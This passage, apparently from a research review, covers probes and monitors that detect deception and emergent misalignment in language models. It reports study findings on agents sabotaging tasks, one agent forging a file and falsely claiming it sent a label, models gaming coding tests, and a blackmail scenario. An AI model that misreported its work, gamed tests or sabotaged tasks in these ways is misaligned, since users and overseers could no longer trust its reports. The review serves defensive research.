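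They also gave the gender instructions in a prompt instead of fine-tuning the model to follow them. The standard probe still did badly, so it seems to be poor at detecting this sort of lie, however the lie arises. The follow-up probe did well (0.85), so fine-tuning is the more likely cause of its drop in performance. Varying the training prompts, as Natarajan and colleagues recommend, didn't improve the standard probe on prompted lies either, and its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

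### More data and larger probes

Earlier probes may have failed because they were too simple and had too little training data. To test this, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources for *Telling FIBS*. They also narrowed the target to statements that the model believes to be false, which excludes true but misleading statements.

In most of the training data, the transcript itself exposes the falsehood. An assistant gives a deceptive answer, for example, and when the user asks whether it answered accurately, it replies "Yes". The researchers trained four kinds of probe on the same six layers:

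- **Linear:** one linear probe per layer, with the scores averaged.
- **Small network:** the same arrangement, with a small neural network for each layer.
- **Covariance:** a probe that combines the layers and measures how the activations vary together from token to token.
- **Axial:** a small transformer that reads every layer and every token of the last exchange.

For the large model Qwen3.5-397B, the linear version has about 25,000 adjustable numbers and the axial one about 7.3 million.

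The hardest tests concerned sabotage. An agent worked on an ordinary task, such as paying back friends after a trip, while its instructions told it to pursue a hidden second task, such as sending money to someone else. After every step, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and filled in both possible replies:

score = (probe's score after "No") − (probe's score after "Yes")

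If the agent has begun its hidden task, "No" is a lie. The subtraction removes anything in the context that raises both scores equally.

The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two sabotage benchmarks. The strongest monitors that read only the agent's visible actions reached 0.977 and 0.976, and cost much more to run. The comparison may favour the probes somewhat, because the agent had read the hidden task in its instructions and the monitors had not. But the steps before the sabotage counted as innocent, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have wrongly flagged those too.

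Larger probes were not always better. This table shows how many sabotage steps each probe caught on SHADE-Arena at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Agent | Linear | Small network | Covariance | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 30.5% | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.1% | 29.9% |

On Kimi K3, the two probes that read many tokens caught about four times as much deception as the linear probe, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra the linear probe did best. It's hard to predict which of these models a new one will resemble.

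The evidence that more training data helps is stronger than the evidence that more varied data does. Performance on SHADE-Arena kept rising up to the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues held the number of transcripts at 39,000 and increased the number of sources from 14 to 28, the mean AUROC changed by at most 0.005. No single source had more than about 7,500 usable transcripts, so in practice getting more data meant adding sources.

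### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

A probe trained on visible contradictions might have learned only to spot contradictions, so Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript alone.

In the first test, a model answered the same multiple-choice question ten times. If it gave the same answer every time, the researchers treated that answer as the model's belief and gave the model a hint pointing to a different one. They then removed the model's reasoning and asked whether it would have answered the same way without the hint. The axial probe was nearly perfect on all but the smallest models. In the second test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. All four probes, including the linear one, had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

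The third test used eight model organisms with hidden goals, seven of them from *Did you lie*. Two such models can deny the same goal in the same words when only one of them is lying. The more complex axial probe barely outperformed the linear probe, with a median AUROC of 0.91 against 0.90. The AUROC was much lower, at 0.63, for one model trained to do badly at mathematics in English, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model doing badly. The researchers suggest that without the example the model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie.

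These results are much better than those in *Did you lie*. In a closer comparison on the seven shared models, the axial probe's median was 0.94 and the older follow-up probe's was 0.75. Single-layer linear probes trained on the new data reached 0.74 to 0.86 at the deeper layers. Judging by the best of those layers, the larger axial probe accounts for about half of the improvement, and the rest could come from the data, the questions or other differences in method.

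Asking the model directly worked about as well as probing it in the hidden-goal test. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked whether it had responded truthfully and measured how strongly it leaned towards admitting a lie, even if it would have denied lying. The median AUROC was 0.91, the same as the axial probe's. This method might work less well on a model trained to resist such questions, and the best probes did beat it in the sabotage tests.

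### What a high AUROC can hide

At a false-positive rate of 2%, the axial probe caught a median of only 40% of the lies about hidden goals, despite its AUROC of 0.91. AUROC averages performance over every possible threshold, including ones no developer would use because they flag half of all honest answers. A detector that caught no lies at false-positive rates below 2% and all of them at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.98.

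The *AgentDecept* benchmark (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as a broken file or an order from an apparent authority. When one agent could not forward a shop's return label because the attachment was unreadable, it wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label. An AI judge checked each report against the record of the agent's actions. Among the runs it could decide, the judge found deception in none of Claude Opus 5's and 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

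The researchers then trained linear probes to detect this kind of misreporting. The probe for falsification, meaning explicit false claims, had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of the 37 cases (18.9%) at a 1% false-positive rate, 21 (56.8%) at 2% and all 37 at 5%. Because the sample was so small, a few different runs would have changed these figures noticeably.

Suppose a developer applies this probe to 10,000 interactions, of which 100 contain a falsification and 9,900 are honest:

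| False-positive rate | Falsifications caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 2% | 57 | 198 | 22% |
| 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |

At 2%, the probe misses 43 falsifications, and almost four in five of its flags are wrong. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common lying is:

correct share = (rate of lying × catch rate) / (rate of lying × catch rate + rate of honesty × false-positive rate)

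At the 2% setting, 76% of flags would be correct if one interaction in ten contained a falsification, but only about 3% would be correct if one in a thousand did.

The real number of false alarms could be considerably higher, because Zhang and colleagues measured the catch rate per run but set the false-positive rate per turn, and their runs averaged 16 turns. If the probe had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm on each turn, it would flag about 28% of honest runs (1 − 0.98¹⁶), which is over 2,700 false alarms instead of 198. Errors within one run probably cluster, so the true number should lie between the two.

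How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged interactions. If a person or a stronger model reviews all of them, the 2% setting in the table still allows more than half of the falsifications to be found by checking 255 interactions out of 10,000. *Did you lie* calls using a detector this way, as part of a wider set of checks, the weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a harmful goal" with at least 95% confidence. The paper describes that as far out of reach, and little in the numbers here contradicts that.

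### Whose deception does the probe detect?

Zhang and colleagues trained the *AgentDecept* probe on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Gemini's deception. GLM was not deceiving anyone itself. When a transcript shows every deletion failing and the agent then reporting success, for example, the probe may have detected the mismatch between the failures and the report in the text. A probe like this could still be useful, especially for proprietary models whose activations outsiders can't access. But its AUROC of 0.979 is not evidence that Gemini represents its own deception linearly, because the probe did not use Gemini's activations.

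Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests are stronger in this respect because their probes read the activations of the model that was acting, although other models had written most of the training transcripts. Even those activations may not be enough in the case Haralambiev warns about, where the model's reasoning endorses the harm and so there is no inner conflict to detect.

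## Does the internal signal appear before misbehaviour during training?

The internal signal usually doesn't appear before the misbehaviour. When researchers checked models every ten training steps, the two mostly appeared at the same check. The evidence is better for another kind of early warning, in which a small share of bad training data changes a model's activations but not its measured behaviour.

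A signal that appears at an earlier training step than misbehaviour is easy to confuse with one that appears at a lower dose of bad data. In the first case, a developer might be able to stop the run before the model misbehaves. The second case compares separate, finished models, and the ones that show the signal may never misbehave. That signal can still reveal contaminated data, even if it isn't an early stage of misbehaviour.

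### Small doses of bad data

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, varying the mix of correct and incorrect ones. One series used code, and another used health advice with subtle errors. At 5% bad data, or 300 examples, the toxic persona latent was already substantially more active, but measured misalignment was still 0%. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

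The rise in the internal signal at 5% predicts how a larger dose would affect another model. It doesn't show that the 5% model was on its way to misbehaving, because that model had already finished training.

The behavioural test may also have been less sensitive than the latent. The latent's activity is continuous, so it can reflect a slight change in every answer, whereas the misalignment score counts only answers beyond a cut-off. On Betley and colleagues' scale, every answer's rating could fall from 90 to 40 and the score would stay at 0%. A test can also miss rare misbehaviour. A model that gives one misaligned answer in 500 has a 55% chance of giving none in a test of 300 answers (0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55).

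A more sensitive measurement would still be useful, particularly for misbehaviour too rare to elicit by prompting. But to show that the latent predicts later misbehaviour, researchers would have to keep training such models on the same data mixture and find that those with a more active latent were more likely to misbehave later.

### A warning from models that cheat

Wang and colleagues found a second possible warning in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on coding tasks. Its 6,000 training answers passed automatic tests by altering the tests, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona latent was more active than in a version trained on honest solutions and less active than in the broadly misaligned models. The researchers call this suggestive evidence of an early warning.

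Cheating had already increased deception and sabotage of oversight, which the main test didn't cover. For example, the model was more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, and it invented more facts about events after its training data ended. The latent rose alongside this misbehaviour, so it seems to have picked up misbehaviour that the main test missed rather than predicted it in advance.

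The toxic persona latent also can't explain everything the model did. Wang and colleagues found that steering the original GPT-4o with it increased sabotage and invented facts, but not false answers about tools. Steering with a separate latent, which is active on conversations where one character deceives another, did increase those false answers.

### A sudden turn in the weights

Turner and colleagues (2025) followed a misalignment direction through a single training run. They used a rank-one adapter, so they had only one vector to track. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026), a theoretical paper that reviews this work, reports that the model learned the direction within a narrow window of training steps. Researchers call such an abrupt change a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

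Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how to detect the change. If v(t) is the adapter's vector at step t, they compute:

turn(t) = cos(v(t − 5) − v(t), v(t + 5) − v(t))

The result is −1 when the vector keeps moving in a straight line, because the two differences point in opposite directions, and 1 when the vector reverses direction. If it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), it turns at a right angle and the result is 0.

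Truong reports that the transition was visible in both the model's behaviour and the adapter. This is evidence that the two change together, but it gives no particular reason to think that the direction appears before the behaviour changes.

Rao and colleagues couldn't reproduce even that result. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The vector turned suddenly at around step 200 of the first stage, but the turn did not correspond to a change in misalignment. In the later stages, the measure of turning rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. This counter-evidence is weaker than it sounds because the paper appears to compare the turn in a rank-one adapter with misalignment scores from a separate rank-32 run.

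Rao and colleagues' experiment also shows how a detail of the data can distort the timing. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model so firmly that further risky advice had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again.

According to Truong's summary, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behaviour changes well after the gradient norm peaks. The gradient norm measures how steeply the training loss changes with the model's weights at a given step. Its peak isn't specific to misalignment, since a model that is quickly learning anything can have a large gradient.

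*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that, in the same study, alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and degraded last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. The gradient peak may therefore mark when the model picks up a new style. Rao and colleagues saw no clear peak in their runs, apart from one at about step 200 that they consider spurious.

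### Checking the activations every ten steps

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether the signal appears before the misbehaviour, in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, they computed a mean-difference direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For harmlessness, for example, they compared activations after prompts describing a safe AI with activations after prompts describing one without safety constraints.

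Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations at the last token. They then measured how far the average had moved along each trait direction:

drift = (average activation now − average activation before fine-tuning) · trait direction

Nghiem and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drift values, and the monitor raised an alarm when the estimate exceeded 6%. They fitted the statistical model on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others. The monitor missed four of the 217 checkpoints with a true rate above 6% and wrongly flagged five of the other 251.

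Misalignment rose above 6% in 24 of the 36 test runs. The monitor's alarm came before the misbehaviour in four of those runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. On average it came 0.4 steps early, and the median was zero. The warning came earlier for Llama 3.1 8B on financial advice, by an average of ten steps, or one checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues describe the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test, rather than as a consistent advance warning.

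This result doesn't rule out an earlier signal, because the researchers fitted the monitor to estimate the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint. A monitor that does this perfectly would give no advance warning. One fitted to predict the rate 20 or 30 steps later might find an earlier signal in the same activations. The five false alarms hint at this, since they all came from runs that later became misaligned and not from the 12 runs that stayed below 6%.

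The measured start of misbehaviour is also imprecise. The model answered 72 questions once each at every checkpoint, so it took five misaligned answers to cross the 6% threshold. A chance difference in one answer could move the apparent start of misalignment by ten steps, which is as large as most of the leads and lags in the experiment.

### Movement that doesn't lead to misbehaviour

An early signal is useful only if it also stays low when misalignment does not follow. Nghiem and colleagues tested this with pairs of fine-tuning runs on the same questions about extreme sports, one with dangerous answers and one with harmless ones. Harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous training in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. But it produced misaligned answers at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4 to 26.4% after dangerous training. The monitor still distinguished most of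 the checkpoints because it used all seven values.

Simpler signals did worse on the main test:

| What the monitor used | Misaligned checkpoints missed | Other checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| The main axis of drift across the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| One "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| The size of the whole activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
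| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The main axis is the combination of traits along which the drift varied most. It accounts for 78.6% of the variation but misses almost a fifth of the misaligned checkpoints. The "evil" direction, which follows a method from Chen and colleagues (2025), catches nearly all of them, but it also flags a quarter of the checkpoints that aren't misaligned.

The monitor needed recalibration for new kinds of training. In most of these experiments the researchers trained low-rank adapters, and the drift built up over about 60 steps. When they trained all the weights, the drift levelled off within ten steps, before the second check, and the monitor missed more than a fifth of misaligned checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the monitor missed every misaligned checkpoint until they refitted it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu warn that fine-tuning can change what a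 latent represents, so a fixed direction may also become less reliable as training goes on.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

The value of an early warning depends on how much useful learning happens before the misbehaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein measured this using only behaviour, not directions. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code for 40 steps. At intervals, they tested how well each model had learned the task and had it complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They counted a checkpoint as misaligned if its completions were significantly worse than those of the same model trained on secure code.

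Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of the 12 models twice. Only two became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. The table gives the last checkpoint before misalignment in these seven runs. They say they saved checkpoints every five steps, but the steps they list are multiples of four.

| Model | Last safe step (of 40) | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
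| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping at the last safe checkpoint would have avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. Misalignment can still appear early in a run: DeepSeek-V3.1 learned the task within eight steps and was misaligned soon afterwards.

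OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give access to checkpoints, so the researchers lowered GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, the gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned disappeared. All 12 models became misaligned, typically after learning only 38.6% of the task, and no run could avoid this while keeping 90% of task performance. They attribute this to bad medical advice being much closer than insecure code to what the alignment test measures, so a model that has learned to give such advice has already learned some of what the test counts as misaligned.

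Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern, mostly with other datasets. In most cases, misalignment increased as the training loss fell, with no long safe period. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, and none produced a clearly better-aligned model at the same training loss. Early stopping therefore seems promising for insecure code but much less so for harmful advice, which most research on misalignment directions uses.

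Even for code, a checkpoint that passes the ordinary test may already have changed. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave adversarial prompts to early-stopped models, DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the version trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like its fully trained, misaligned version. Some of the damage to Qwen had evidently happened before the ordinary test could detect it. A signal in the activations would be most useful in this situation, but the researchers did not record activations at those checkpoints.

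## Can activations show what a model will do before it does it?

Activations only partly show what a model will do. Activations recorded before a model acts often predict the action better than chance, but much of that success comes from information about the situation, such as how harmful the request is. In many cases the action is also not yet determined, because the model picks each word partly at random and a single sentence can change the outcome.

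Developers can use a warning during training to stop a bad training run. Once a model is in use, a warning during a response could also prevent a single bad action, such as a fraudulent payment. This should be easier with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, because a monitor can read activations from hundreds of words before the model acts.

### The sentence where a trace turns deceptive

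To find out when a lie becomes likely, Merrill and Srivastava sampled alternative endings. They take a reasoning trace (the text a model writes before answering), keep everything up to the end of a certain sentence, and have the model finish the rest 50 times. The share of endings that are deceptive is the deception rate at that sentence. They repeat this at other sentences and look for sudden changes:

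change at sentence k = (rate after sentence k) − (rate after sentence k − 1)

A commitment juncture is a sentence where the rate changes by more than 0.3. The juncture is deceptive if the rate rises and honest if it falls.

Suppose a model is playing the card game Bluff. It has to play fives but holds none. It can be honest and play no cards, or put down two fours and call them fives. After the seventh sentence of its reasoning, 11 of the 50 endings are deceptive, a rate of 0.22. After the eighth sentence, in which it decides to play the fours, 38 of the 50 endings are deceptive, a rate of 0.76. The rate rises by 0.54, so the eighth sentence is a deceptive juncture.

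With 50 endings, the standard error is at most about 0.07 for a rate (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50)) and at most 0.10 for the difference between two rates. A change of 0.3 is therefore about three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. A rise from 0.1 to 0.45 counts as a juncture even though most endings would still be honest, so a juncture isn't necessarily the "point of no return" in the paper's title.

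Merrill and Srivastava built five environments in which fixed rules determine whether the model deceived:

- **Bluff:** the player puts down cards that don't match the rank it announces.
- **Maze Guide:** a guide earns money for every instruction, and recommends a move that isn't on a shortest path.
- **Investment Advisor:** an advisor recommends the product that pays the highest commission and is worst for the client.
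- **Car Sales:** a seller hides or plays down a known defect.
- **Offer Negotiation:** a job candidate claims to have a better offer than they really have.

The dataset pairs an honest trace with a deceptive one from the same prompt, using only scenarios in which the model was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive. This is a strength of the design, because differences between prompts can't explain why one trace in a pair ends honestly and the other doesn't. The dataset contains 100,000 traces from four models: three small ones trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

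| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture | Average position of the first one | Honest traces with an honest juncture |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% of the way through | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |

Deceptive junctures tend to come fairly late, but in three of the four models most deceptive traces don't have one. In those traces the deception rate may have risen gradually or been high from the beginning. The search could also have missed some junctures, since it measured the rate at only 14 or 15 points in a typical trace. GPT-OSS-20B turned sharply towards honesty much more often than towards deception. Most of its honest traces contain a fall of more than 0.3, which has to start from a rate above 0.3, so the model had a substantial chance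 of deceiving at some point in those traces.

The prompts don't tell the models to deceive, but some come close. The maze guide's goal is to keep the explorer in the maze for longer, and the car seller has to choose between two actions labelled "disclose" and "conceal". Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model in such a scenario may be playing a character without intending to mislead anyone. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels identify deceptive actions rather than intent, and that a bad move in the maze could be a mistake. The guide's prompt lists the shortest directions, which should make such mistakes less common.

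### Recognising the turn in an unfamiliar setting

Merrill and Srivastava then trained classifiers to recognise deceptive junctures. They trained on four environments and tested on the fifth, so a classifier couldn't succeed by learning the habits of one game. The text features were counts of words and word pairs, weighted towards rarer ones. The activation features came from the last token of the sentence at the final layer. The attention features summarised where that token's attention went, for example how much of it fell on the current sentence rather than earlier ones, and how this had changed since the previous sentence. The table gives the average AUROC in the unseen environment:

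| Features | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the latest sentence | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| Raw activations | 0.645 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.653 |
| Attention | 0.673 | 0.641 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| Attention and compressed activations | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.728 |

Word counts were nearly useless because the vocabulary of deception changes with the setting. In Investment Advisor, the sentences that indicate deception mention commission and risk, while in Car Sales they mention concealing and revealing. The internal features generalized better across settings, but an AUROC of 0.755 is far too low for a monitor used on its own. When trained on one environment instead of four, the best combination for each model reached between 0.654 and 0.714.

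All of these classifiers were boosted decision trees, which add up the results of many small sets of yes-or-no rules, such as whether a certain entry is above a set value. They can pick up patterns that no weighted sum can capture. The raw activations therefore contain information about junctures, but the scores of 0.645 to 0.714 are not direct evidence that a direction represents junctures. The paper's appendix describes the activation features as a test of whether junctures are "linearly recoverable", but testing that would require a linear classifier.

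The comparison with text is also less impressive than it looks, because word counts are a weak baseline. Merrill and Srivastava showed crowdworkers extracts from traces that ended deceptively. When the extract stopped just before the juncture, the majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases and found the rest unclear. Including the juncture raised the share predicted as deceptive to 78.7%. People can therefore usually recognize the turn from the text once it has happened, and a language model could probably detect it too. Another missing baseline is the number of sentences so far. Junctures tend to come late, so a classifier might beat chance just by tracking how long the model has been reasoning.

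The text does seem to reveal much less before the turn. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B moral dilemmas, such as whether to accept praise for a teammate's work. They cut each reasoning trace just before it revealed the decision, leaving an average of 996 words. They then had Gemini 3 Flash predict the outcome. Its predictions were correct for about 97% of the traces that led to an honest recommendation but only about 53% of those that led to a deceptive one. This suggests that Gemini mostly guessed "honest" when it was unsure. Many traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

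### Why nobody can foresee every turn

Merrill and Srivastava's classifiers are given the sentence that causes the jump, so they detect a juncture as it forms rather than forecast it. That could still be useful, because a system could delete the sentence and have the model continue from the one before. There is also a mathematical limit on how good a forecast could be.

The deception rate before a sentence is the average of the rates after each sentence the model might write next, weighted by each sentence's probability. Suppose the rate is 0.22 and the model is about to write one of two sentences, one that makes deception certain and one that rules it out. The first must have a probability of 22%, since 0.22 × 1 + 0.78 × 0 = 0.22. A perfect reading of the activations could show that a decisive sentence was coming but not which one, because the model hasn't sampled it yet.

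Yuan and colleagues found that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. When they resampled the reasoning, paraphrased the dilemma or added random noise to the activations, deceptive answers flipped to honest ones much more often than the reverse. They also made Gemma 3 4B choose an answer after every sentence of its reasoning. In traces where reasoning changed the model's initial answer, the model held deceptive answers for fewer sentences in a row than honest ones. A probe could therefore correctly identify the answer the model favors halfway through its reasoning and still be wrong about the final answer.

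### Intervening at the turn

Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether particular attention heads contribute to the turn to deception. They took the text just before a deceptive juncture and compared two possible next sentences, one deceptive and one honest. For each head, they used a gradient, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did for latents, to estimate how much less probable the deceptive sentence would become if they replaced the head's output on that sentence with its output on the honest sentence.

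They ranked the heads by this estimate and kept the smallest set that cut the typical probability of each token in the deceptive sentence by at least half. They chose the heads using Bluff alone, then actually replaced their outputs in the other environments. The table gives the average reduction in typical token probability in those environments. As controls, they took replacement outputs from deceptive sentences in unrelated traces, and they replaced the outputs of random heads.

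| Model | Heads replaced | Honest outputs | Unrelated deceptive outputs | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 52.8% | 18.7% | 12.6% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 48.2% | 20.6% | 11.4% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 30.7% | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 77.3% | 69.1% | 28.8% |

A small set of attention heads selected using a card game evidently also affects deceptive sentences about cars and salaries. In the two Qwen models, substituting honest outputs into those heads had more than twice the effect of substituting unrelated deceptive ones. In GPT-OSS-20B the two effects were close, so most of the effect there may come from disrupting the heads, regardless of what is substituted.

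The measure also covers only one exact sentence. If that sentence has 20 tokens, halving the typical per-token probability makes it about a million times (2²⁰) less likely, but the model could still produce the same plan in other words. The replacement results therefore don't establish that the model would deceive less.

Merrill and Srivastava tested directly whether steering changes behaviour, in R1-Distill Qwen-7B only. For each of the 32 heads, they computed a mean-difference direction pointing from deceptive to honest sentences in Bluff. They picked ten points per environment where the model was likely to deceive but had not yet committed to deceiving, and added the directions while it wrote the next 50 tokens. The deception rate fell in every environment, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. They regard this as a lower bound on the effect of steering, because the model could return to deception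 once the steering stopped.

The study's most direct evidence on linear representation is that fixed vectors from one setting reduced deception in others, so something about the turn is at least partly linear and shared across settings. But the effect was modest and required a separate vector for each of 32 attention heads.

### Signals from before and during the reasoning

Linear probes have had more success at predicting whether a model will refuse a harmful request. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open reasoning models that had become less likely to refuse after training on mathematics and science. The researchers cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and recorded whether it refused. The probe's input was the last-layer activation at the end of the sentence, compressed to 50 numbers.

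They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of actual refusals that were predicted. For the model s1.1-7B, on a standard set of harmful requests, the linear probe scored 69.1, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model that read the text, and 27.0 for random guessing. On two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe had the best F1, but the best text classifier did slightly better on another common measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

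Chan and colleagues gave the probe increasing amounts of the model's reasoning, and its F1 rose steadily, from about 50 with none of it to between 75 and 80 with all of it. They conclude that a monitor needs roughly half the reasoning for a reliable prediction. The probe scored about 50 from the prompt alone, so a good part of its success must come from detecting which requests the model tends to refuse.

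Whether to use a tool is a simpler decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, gave two small reasoning models a request and a list of available tools, and trained linear probes to predict whether the model would call one. Just before the reasoning began, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. It dropped early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The predictions made before the reasoning and at its end agreed over 80% of the time.

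They then steered with the mean-difference direction from that first position. At the strongest setting, this reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. A control direction for true and false statements reversed none. One model, asked to play the song "Baby Shark", had only a tool for setting the volume. It explained that it couldn't play music when it wasn't steered, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

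These results suggest that the visible reasoning sometimes justifies a choice the model was already likely to make. But whether the model calls a tool depends largely on whether the prompt lists a suitable one, so the probe may have detected a suitable tool rather than a decision. The steering results make it less likely that this is all the probe detected. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector throughout the reasoning, so they haven't shown that the state before the first word determines the outcome.

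*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that during an answer, activations often revealed reward hacking (cheating to score well on a task) while the visible output still looked harmless or ambiguous.

### The situation or the action?

The most direct challenge to this kind of monitoring is *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, a paper by Fomin, David and LeVi for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested three methods on three models, and each method looked good until they checked whether it could predict an action.

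The first method used a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from the original model (AUROC 1.000). Fomin and colleagues then applied it to 143 contexts just before the assistant's turn, and it crossed its threshold in none of them. They also started the model's answer with unsafe text, and the direction flagged none of the 342 cases where the model continued in the same way. It evidently represented a difference between the two models that had little to do with what the fine-tuned one was about to do. A lower threshold might have flagged some cases, but a developer would have to choose it before knowing the outcomes.

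The second method used probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of an unsafe opening. Probes identified the subject of the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject and tested on another gave no improvement in five of the six combinations.

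The third method used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B-IT, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The directions made sense as representations of emotions. When two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the model's activations were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed, as expected, because the same tokens produce the same activations. Steering with the emotion directions had an effect, but it looked less specific when Fomin and colleagues also steered with directions for cats, weather, sports and geography. The single control direction in the tool-call experiment may therefore not have been enough.

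Other results fit this explanation. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) predicted harmful answers from the activations of seven reasoning models, using small neural networks rather than linear probes. Predictions from the last token alone had an average AUROC of 0.72, while combining the strongest signals from the prompt and the whole reasoning trace gave 0.925. Single-token predictions were too unstable, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1.

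Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained some of the probes on the models' actual behaviour and others only to recognise harmful content in labelled examples. On Qwen3-14B, the first kind scored 0.972 and the second 0.959. The researchers welcome this result because the second kind of training data is much easier to collect. But it also suggests that a probe can score very well on this test by detecting harmful material, without using any information about the model's decisions.

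The methods caught only about 40% of the hard cases, where the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful, while wrongly flagging 5% of the other cases.

Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe is open to the same objection, because the trigger in the prompt had already determined the action. In most settings, the situation does not determine the action.

### A later answer does not reveal an earlier decision

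Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that asking a model afterwards what it was planning can't show that the decision existed earlier. The paper calls the mistake of inferring an earlier decision from a later report "deferred commitment".

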